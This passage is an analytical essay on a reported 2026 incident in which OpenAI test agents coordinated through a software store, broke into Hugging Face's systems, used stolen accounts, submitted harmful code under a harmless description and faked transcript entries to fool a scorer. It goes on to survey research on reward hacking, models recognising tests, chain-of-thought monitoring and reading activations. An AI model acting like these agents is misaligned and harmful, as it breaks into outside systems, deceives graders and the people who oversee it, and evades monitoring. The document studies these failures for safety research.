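The analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent. They chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer rather than by stealing answers. They had no time to check the labels carefully, and they think the two motives are hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's record to see how the scorer had judged it.

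OpenAI's technical report and early press coverage both give the other motive, describing the agents as looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Two facts that don't depend on the labels support the view that the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had no reason to expect a genuine solution to exist. They also had the flags, but thought they still needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned. OpenAI could have kept the answers out of reach if the agents were after those, but if they wanted to know how the scorer worked, telling them might have removed much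 of the reason for the attack.

The investigators' explanation rests partly on their trust in AI analysts, which limited their confidence in it. They found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

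The records also had gaps. Agents had faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, though all the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests. OpenAI also let the investigators publish no more than thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own report for including almost none. Outsiders can therefore check the investigators' interpretation against only a few of the passages behind it. Even with all the passages, they would not know how well a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior.

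### The boundary the agents kept

Pachocki found it odd that the agents did not trick people into giving them access (social engineering), even though they crossed many other lines that their training should have taught them to respect.

Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found it could send email from a computer its group had taken over. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked on the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent did not send it.

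One unsent email is weak evidence for a general rule, and other agents did mislead people in smaller ways. One of them requested access to a dataset from a stolen account that it chose because the account looked well established, which made approval more likely. The harmless description on the harmful code would also have deceived anyone who read it. If the agents had a rule, it was narrower than "do not manipulate people", and someone relying on the broader rule would have failed to predict the request from the stolen account.

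Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent joined in. One agent refused to take part, and another stayed in the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One of these decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell. The rest apparently never weighed loyalty to other agents against loyalty to people, because informing people did not come up. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the agents' silence as an explicit choice of other AI agents over people,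 but the records support a less dramatic description.

### Three readings of the same records

Readers of the two reports have offered three main explanations for the agents' behaviour: the agents were imitating human hackers and programmers, they were pursuing what training had rewarded, or they had goals that human terms do not fit.

The case that the agents were imitating people starts with how they wrote. They greeted successes with "BOOM!" and "OH MY GOD!", and they gave one another assignments, deadlines and vetoes. According to a BBC report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, they were repeating the kind of comments that hackers and programmers make in the training data. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in the report, compared them with the curious teenage hacker he used to be, the kind who will eventually try every way in if given a computer, a set of passwords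 and a challenge.

Imitation could also explain the vetoed email. Professional security testers often agree not to trick a client's staff, and an agent that had learned from their writing might follow the same rule even while breaking into systems. Imitation is a weaker explanation for whom the agents tried to deceive. A teenage hacker worries about being caught by people, but these agents hardly ever wrote about hiding from people. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and in every case the investigators saw, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer.

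We would expect this if the agents were pursuing what training had rewarded. OpenAI likewise interprets the incident as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. It reviewed the research model's training and found similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no control for this. The agent took over the computer it was running on, changed the time from there and received the reward too. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

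The reading also predicts that agents would misbehave less when they could earn their reward honestly, because they would have little need to cheat. The 22 per cent of tasks that no model had solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this gap may arise simply because an agent that solves its task stops work and has less time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to join.

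The agents' sacrifices are harder to explain by reward. Some ran experiments on themselves that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn how the scorer or the test environment worked. Many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag and so had little to lose. But one that still had a large allowance hesitated until others urged it on, then wrote that its own prospects were perhaps near zero and that "sacrifice" was "rational". Another had invented one of these experiments but dropped its own attempt minutes before submitting because the risk to its task was too high.

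OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to channels nobody had approved. If so, training had given the agents several habits that usually helped them score well, rather than a single goal of scoring well, and one of those habits sometimes made them score worse.

Those who doubt that human terms fit the agents at all point to how readily people use such terms when they read the agents' messages. Gizmodo wrote of groupthink, altruism and peer pressure, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a civilisation. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) replies that Patel's account "was compelling because it was understandable". It argues that the models work in mathematics and look like people talking only because their output is in English.

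"Altruism" is a hard word to apply to these agents. Among people, it means accepting a loss to help someone else, but most of these agents were copies of one model. If an agent helps a copy of itself, we could call it generous or say that the model is serving its own ends. The two descriptions lead to different forecasts, since the second suggests that agents would help only their own copies. But agents running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the same board and joined the same attack. This is some evidence against the second description, though both models came from OpenAI and probably had similar training.

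This reading is the weakest of the three for forecasting, because it implies that predictions made in human terms will sometimes fail, but not when or how. Most of what happened in July can be described as cheating on a test, using ordinary words for the aim, the false belief and the method. To support the reading, researchers would need to find something like a xeno-representation, an internal state that predicts which agents join an attack better than any description in terms of scores, teams or rules does.

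Imitation and reward could both have shaped the agents' behaviour, and their effects are hard to separate. A model could learn from human writing how hackers talk and organise themselves, then learn from rewards when to behave like them. Reward better explains details that imitation doesn't, such as whom the agents chose to deceive.

### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers could test these readings by rerunning the agents with one thing changed. If they truthfully told the agents that only the flag counted, agents pursuing a reward should submit it and stop, while agents imitating curious hackers should sometimes keep exploring. Researchers could also compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Behaviour learned from human writing should be present before reinforcement learning begins, while behaviour learned from rewards should grow as training rewards more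 shortcuts. The rise that OpenAI found during training fits the reward explanation, but OpenAI was examining its own model, and other things also change during training.

OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model, so Wijk and colleagues could not run the most direct tests, such as questioning it. Their work also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had listed this among the questions that such an investigation should answer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The independent investigators had the agents' reasoning but not the history of their training. OpenAI had both, but it published hardly any of the reasoning.

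OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would attack outside systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A drive that operated regardless of circumstances would not respond so strongly to a change of instructions. The result is compatible with both imitation and reward, since instructions can change which character a model plays and which behaviour it has learned to expect a reward for.

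In a smaller incident in 2026, an agent attacked a reviewer's reputation after the reviewer rejected its code, and its motive is also unclear. If a person did this, we would call it revenge, and we would expect it even when it could achieve nothing. An agent trying to get its code accepted would attack only while the decision could still be reversed. An agent imitating programmers' public quarrels might attack whenever the exchange began to resemble one. A single attack is consistent with all three explanations. To narrow them down, someone with a copy of the agent could repeat the rejection many times, make it final in half of the cases, and compare how often the agent attacks in each half.

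### Where threat analysts' analogies fail

Security analysts usually explain an intrusion by profiling the attacker. In *Signals in the Noise*, published less than three weeks before the break-in, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) tried to profile an AI system in the same way, drawing partly on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety. They used the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its attacker, tools, infrastructure and victim. As far as they know, nobody had formally applied such a framework to a non-human attacker before.

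The analogy with human attackers breaks down in three places: the attacker's goals and context, the speed and scale of its actions together with the difficulty of tracing them, and the lack of insight into how the system works. All three mattered in July. The intruders were AI agents trying to pass a test, but an analyst who sees hundreds of coordinated intruders inside a company's production systems would normally suspect a government or a criminal gang and look for something worth stealing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

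The failure of the analogy can be useful. The specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought that two of the best signs of an out-of-control AI system would be using great sophistication for a trivial aim and doing far more than a task requires. Both signs fit the Hugging Face attack well, although the paper's framework had not been tested on any confirmed case when the paper appeared. An analyst can look for both signs without knowing what the system is like inside. But an analyst has to know the aim to see that it is trivial, and Hugging Face could not easily have known it from the attack alone.

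The paper's two profiles fit the incident less well. One is an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself, which the paper described as beyond the proven abilities of current systems. The other is an institution's legitimately deployed agent that goes beyond its instructions. The July agents escaped and gathered resources like the first, but did so to finish an assigned task, like the second.

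### What earlier behaviour could have predicted

OpenAI could have expected trouble without settling the question of motive, because its agents had done much of this before. On 8 May an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not access, and it tried to reach the internet through the software store. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. By late May some had reached the internet, and in late June agents taking ExploitGym gained control of the store.

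A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and to agents using the store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the store. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

Someone with these records could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would look for one another and for a way out, much as the dog owner predicts that her dog will stop at the gatepost. The same person would have been less likely to foresee the attack on Hugging Face or the attempts to deceive an imaginary scorer, which depended on what the agents read and found as they worked. The evidence for the simpler prediction had not reached the people who had to make it. OpenAI reports that the leaders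 responsible for responding to incidents did not know how significant the messages were when testing resumed.

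## Predicting AI from its behaviour, written reasoning and internal states

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not rerun the research model behind most of it. Researchers can usually copy a model, put it in the same situation a hundred times, change one word of its instructions and record the numbers inside it as it works. Nobody can rerun a person, so nobody could check how Charles, the pupil whose grades fell when he moved to the basement, would have done that term at the dining-room table. If these advantages make up for people's unfamiliarity with machines, we can predict a mind very unlike our own.

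### Rerunning a model with one thing changed

*Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, an automated system that runs such experiments. CHIVE gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for odd behaviour in the responses. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and counts how often the behaviour recurs after each edit.

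In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In a third case, a model helped an employee get round a safety review, apparently because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

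An investigation costs about $1 to $2, and its counts remain valid even if the investigator's explanation of them is wrong. But it covers only the edits someone thought to try, and some edits have effects that follow no evident rule. For example, a slight rewording changed a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Researchers also can't rerun an event unless they can recreate its conditions. The July attack grew out of messages among many agents and the weaknesses of a real company's systems, which would be much harder to reproduce than a conversation.

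### Predicting choices and successes

To predict a model in many situations, an observer needs something more general than a list of edits. One option is Dennett's intentional stance, in which the observer works out what the model believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested how well this works on nine models.

Each decision depended on one unknown fact. The fact might be whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) was a werewolf, or which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and a model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. In three it estimated how likely the fact was, and in the other 13 it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

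Most of the decisions came in equivalent sets. In one prompt, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. In another, it could take a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who wants the best average result should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same probability in each prompt. That probability is 1/(r + 1), where r is the number of points the bet can win, or how many times worse it is to miss a case than to screen a healthy patient.

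Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. Nobody can observe it directly, so they inferred it from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For decision j they assumed that

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and βⱼ determines how sharply the model switches. If a model's answers to different prompts had little to do with one another, no single number could predict them.

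For the most capable models, the hidden number z predicted the answers well. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers, while the best forecasts of children's lives in the Fragile Families study accounted for about 20 per cent. That comparison exaggerates how predictable the models are, because the predictions drew on the same model's other answers about the same case. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

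In a harder test, the observer had to predict answers to a kind of prompt it had never seen the model answer, such as the bets, or decisions in an unfamiliar domain. For this they used one α and one β for all the prompts, and the threshold τ that each prompt implied:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0, the threshold is 20 per cent and the model's belief is 30 per cent. The model will recommend screening about 75 per cent of the time if β is 2, and more than 99 per cent of the time if β is 10. The more capable models switched more sharply, and the formula still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in their answers. It lost much more of its accuracy for weaker models.

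Smolin and Wilder did not test why more capable models were more coherent. Part of the reason may be that these models follow instructions better. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently, and this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. It cannot explain everything, because the first formula gives every prompt its own α and β, which allows for a model that always misreads the odds in the same way, and weaker models were still harder to predict. Their answers seem to have been noisier as well.

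In this setting, more capable models were easier to predict. A person who knows little about kidneys could predict what a strong model would recommend by first asking it for a probability. For the best models, that one answer provided more than 90 per cent of the predictive accuracy of all the other answers combined.

However, copies of a model can come to disagree. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers from a copy that had reasoned separately still helped predict a model's decisions, but usually less than the model's own answers did. An observer may therefore need an agent's history as well as a copy of its weights to predict it after it has been working for days.

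These were also single decisions, and the prompts named the unknown fact and often the stakes. The agents in July acted on a belief about a scorer that did not exist. Somebody might have discovered this belief by asking them how likely something was to read their transcripts, but only if they had thought of the question.

Predicting whether a model will succeed at a task is different from predicting what it will choose. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated test questions on 18 scales according to what an answer demands, such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of a subject. They estimated from a model's past results how much of each demand it could meet, and used this profile to predict its success on new questions. The participants in Vafa's survey had to generalise from one answer, and they assumed that abilities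 go together as they do in people. The profile doesn't rely on that assumption, so it can show that a model copes with difficult subject knowledge but fails at modest amounts of planning.

### Models that recognise tests

Anyone who predicts a model's actions from its past behaviour assumes that it will keep behaving as it did when researchers tested it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, published evidence that this assumption may be false. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction, before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

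But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning to make the model more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and nobody could tell from the test scores how much would last in ordinary use.

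People also behave better when an inspector visits, but an inspector can visit a restaurant without notice on a normal evening. A test for a model is usually an imitation of a real situation, and the person who wrote it may have left clues that it is a test. Testing more copies of the model or repeating the test does not help if every copy detects the same clues. The researchers could detect the problem only because the models had written that they might be in a test.

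### Why written reasoning was informative and is becoming less so

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models generalise. The case for it is that reasoning models owe much of their ability to working through problems in words, so a plan that needs a lot of working out should appear in the text. Also, if developers reward only the result and never judge the reasoning, training does not directly encourage a model to hide anything there. OpenAI kept the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, mainly so that nobody would later have to train the reasoning to look presentable.

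Reading models' written reasoning has worked well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that it can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and answers. The July investigation also depended on reading the agents' reasoning, since their actions alone would hardly have shown that they were worried about an imaginary scorer.

Pachocki nevertheless expects the method to become less reliable, for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other agents and requests to tools. Developers have to grade those messages in training, for instance to stop a model being rude or giving away secrets, and this may also affect the reasoning next to them. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, larger and better pre-training lets models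 solve more problems without writing anything down for a monitor to read.

OpenAI's earlier measurements were more encouraging. OpenAI tracked o3 and GPT-5.1 during training and found little loss on average in how well a monitor could catch misbehaviour. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter and harder to monitor during training, as we would expect from Pachocki's last reason. His more recent, more pessimistic judgement is based on OpenAI's tests of later models, but his essay does not give the results.

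Written reasoning can also become hard to read without any attempt to hide it. o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor doubts that this was a more efficient language, since an efficient language would have no reason to repeat a word. He thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to normal writing. Another contributor compares such text to the private shorthand in his own notes. If either is right, the thinking behind the strange words may be ordinary.

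Even readable reasoning may leave out the cause of what a model does. When run on reasoning models, CHIVE found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the chain of thought, and some chains of thought that misrepresented the cause. Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of written reasoning with monitors that directly access a network's internal states.

### Turning internal states into sentences

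Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word the model processes. Activations are easy to record but mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a way to turn activations into English.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction ĥ comes close to h. To measure success, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

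FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means the activation can be recovered perfectly from the description. Before this training, the researchers taught both copies using another model's summaries of text. This kept the descriptions in ordinary English and gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on three Claude models raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

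The descriptions helped explain some puzzling behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line declaring that it had not. It wrote nothing about why, but the descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader.

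Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse and edited related words to match. The reconstructor converted both versions into numbers, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model's next line then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

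The researchers ran a similar test with a prompt that asked for an odd number but also contained a formula rewarding even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to refer to a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't tell the model to choose an odd number, so it seems to have changed something the model used in choosing. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

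### Whether the descriptions are true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that recovering an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that the description is true. A false description can also pick something out, as the philosopher Keith Donnellan showed with an example in 1966. If you ask who the man drinking a martini is, a friend may know exactly whom you mean, even though the man's glass contains water.

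Some researchers prefer to test an explanation by checking what it predicts about the model. In an earlier study, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test. But tracing the features for a single prompt takes hours of skilled work.

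Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the meaning of their descriptions matters. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French only slightly reduced the reconstructor's accuracy, so the two copies had probably not developed a secret code. Deleting true statements about the text reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones. But the verbaliser made many false statements, and further training did not reduce them. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, it might name a historical source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers therefore look for themes and for statements that recur at several points in the text, which are more often true. They could check this rule only for statements about the text the model was reading, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking.

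Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the verbaliser's false statements by adding a reward for accuracy near the end of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague. They also found that longer training could make the descriptions less useful even as the reconstructions improved. After early gains, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem or when it judged a book to have been written. Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and these may not contain what an investigator wants to know.

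### What the descriptions reveal about tests

The method is well suited to detecting unspoken recognition of tests, which neither behaviour nor written reasoning would show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing recognition if the description of any point referred to a test. Of 50 records of programmers using Claude at Anthropic, 2 met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers therefore treated rates up to about 5 per cent as background noise.

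The rate exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a message from someone working in a laboratory, the rate usually fell and never rose.

These percentages are useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often a model thinks it is being tested. The choice of 50 points was arbitrary, and counting a mention at any one of them makes a positive result more likely. The method can also miss cases where the model recognises a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's own reasoning did, because few of the sampled points fell near the relevant sentences.

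Šekrst and Geld add that a different internal state could explain the same results. A model might respond to the artificial style of a prompt without having any belief about being tested. If so, rewriting the prompt would still lower the count. For some predictions the difference doesn't matter, because in either case behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. It does matter if developers respond by making prompts sound natural. A model that reacted only to style would then behave as it does in ordinary use, but one that was checking for signs of a test might detect others.

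### Whether looking inside improves predictions

A good description of a model's present state may be a poor guide to what the model would do in a different situation. *Would this change your answer?* tested this. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated how likely the edit was to change a certain behaviour. It made some predictions from the conversation alone, and for others it could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations, one of which was a natural language autoencoder.

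None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output nearly always mentioned the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour in question, but it hardly ever connected the two. The autoencoder's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, then a final question with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the final question wrong, they tried to tell from its activations whether the mark had misled it. Descriptions of the activations helped somewhat, but neither longer training nor a better design made them more helpful. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about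 what the model would have done without the mark. A recording of a commuter's brain as she boards her train might tell us little about what she would have done if the train had been cancelled.

Reruns show how edits change a model's behaviour. CHIVE trained models on the measured results of its experiments, and they became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including in kinds of test that the training had not covered. The models may have learned general facts about which edits matter, as an experienced teacher learns which wordings of a question confuse pupils, so the improvement doesn't show that they learned to examine their own internal workings.

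Tools that read a model's internal states have done better at finding things that developers deliberately hid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. AI investigators with a natural language autoencoder could discover the reason for the model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this. The autoencoder did not help the investigators find more of the odd behaviours themselves. But someone who knows the reason can guess at further cases, so discovering it may improve predictions more than describing any one internal state.

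Reading activations this way takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many of the transcripts from July ran to millions. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the computation, but Bazzani and Mossing found that this works only for some kinds of information. Averaging helped reveal that a model was inventing a result, which showed up across a whole passage, but it obscured a secret word that showed up mainly at one point. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a natural language autoencoder loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of a model, so developers can keep using it after a small update.

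### J-space and what a model can put into words

Wes Gurnee and colleagues approached internal states through their effect on what a model writes later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from a tool of calculus. If h is a list of internal numbers and y a list of later outputs, the Jacobian is the table of all the values

∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ

each of which is the rate at which output i changes as internal number j changes. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, the lens finds patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space. They compare it to a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience according to which the brain makes some information available to many processes at once, including speech.

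J-space accounts for only part of a model's internal activity. A concept that is active there but has not yet appeared in the text could give a monitor early warning of what the model is about to write. Monitoring J-space would be less useful for behaviour that depends on activity outside it, which the model may be unable to put into words. One possible example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in training that makes a model behave differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to state its own trigger even when researchers can find it by analysing the network.

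Whether a pattern is in J-space also doesn't determine whether it is a xeno-representation, an internal distinction for which people have no adequate concept. A model might be unable to report a distinction that any person would understand once researchers found it. It might also have a word-like pattern that is ready to influence its writing but matches no human concept.

### A character, or an agent behind the character

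If the persona selection model is right and the Assistant is a character learned from human writing, people can analyse its beliefs and aims in nearly human terms. Marks and his co-authors contrast this with the shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On that view, the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the part of the Assistant. Pierucci and colleagues quote Marks and his co-authors as warning that the network's goals might be "alien or inscrutable".

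The two views lead to different forecasts. If there is only a character, its behaviour should change when instructions or training change the character. If there is an agent behind the character, some aim should persist through all the characters it plays. Years of good behaviour by the Assistant might then not help predict what the agent does when that aim conflicts with the role. Researchers could test the two views by giving the same network very different characters and looking for an aim that none of those characters would have.

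Research on internal states has shown that a network contains more information than its character expresses. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The network had evidently picked up information that the Assistant did not use when asked. This isn't much evidence of a second agent, because a network can hold extra information without having separate aims, and a novelist also knows things that her characters don't. The effect may also fade, since Opus 4.8 could judge these things much more accurately from the text alone.

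The script with the macro need not be evidence of a second agent, even though Mythos Preview apparently intended to mislead a grader and wrote nothing about it. Cheating on a test and keeping quiet about it is very human behaviour, and a character that had learned to value high marks would do the same. OpenAI's finding that different instructions could make attacks more than a hundred times rarer also fits a character better than it fits a fixed underlying aim.

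Pachocki describes a third possibility, in which a model starts with a well-behaved character and then goes through long training on very difficult goals. It can learn to reason as people do when they want a particular conclusion, so that its thoughts still sound principled but end up permitting whatever achieves the goal. This doesn't require a hidden agent. An observer who relied on the character's stated principles would predict its actions wrongly, but one who knew what training had rewarded might predict them correctly.

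### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Language models learn from human writing, so they are a poor test of whether people can understand concepts that no human ever had. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a better test because it learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal states and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

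The researchers searched for patterns of activity in AlphaZero that separated its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that helped another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves. For each of these patterns, which they treated as concepts, they collected positions in which it mattered. The four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, and finally attempted new positions involving the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

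Four grandmasters are too few to show how large the benefit was, but they apparently learned something from the examples that the researchers had not explained to them in words. People can therefore learn an unfamiliar distinction even if nobody has a name for it, and finding it inside a machine may be the first step.

Chess made the teaching easier than it would be elsewhere. The grandmasters had spent their lives on the game, they could see the whole position, and they could compare their moves with AlphaZero's. A person monitoring a language model who wanted to learn an unfamiliar concept from it would have to find situations where the concept mattered among all the model's uses. She would also need a way to check whether she had learned it, perhaps by predicting when researchers would find the concept's pattern inside the model active in new conversations.

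## Minds that combine a person and a machine

No merged mind exists. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero still chose their own moves, and people who work with a chatbot still decide whether to take its advice. We have to rely on proposals, and on studies of people who use AI or have electrodes in their brains, to judge how predictable a merged mind would be.

### What people have proposed

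Vinge used the term intelligence amplification for technology that makes people more capable by improving how they get and share information. In 1993 he thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the human brain has already solved the hardest problems. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and experiments connecting the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures.

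He had hoped that amplification would also be safer than AI, but he couldn't show that it was. People evolved to treat competition as deadly, so an enhanced person might be more dangerous than a machine built from scratch. In that case, the danger would come from motives that other people understand well.

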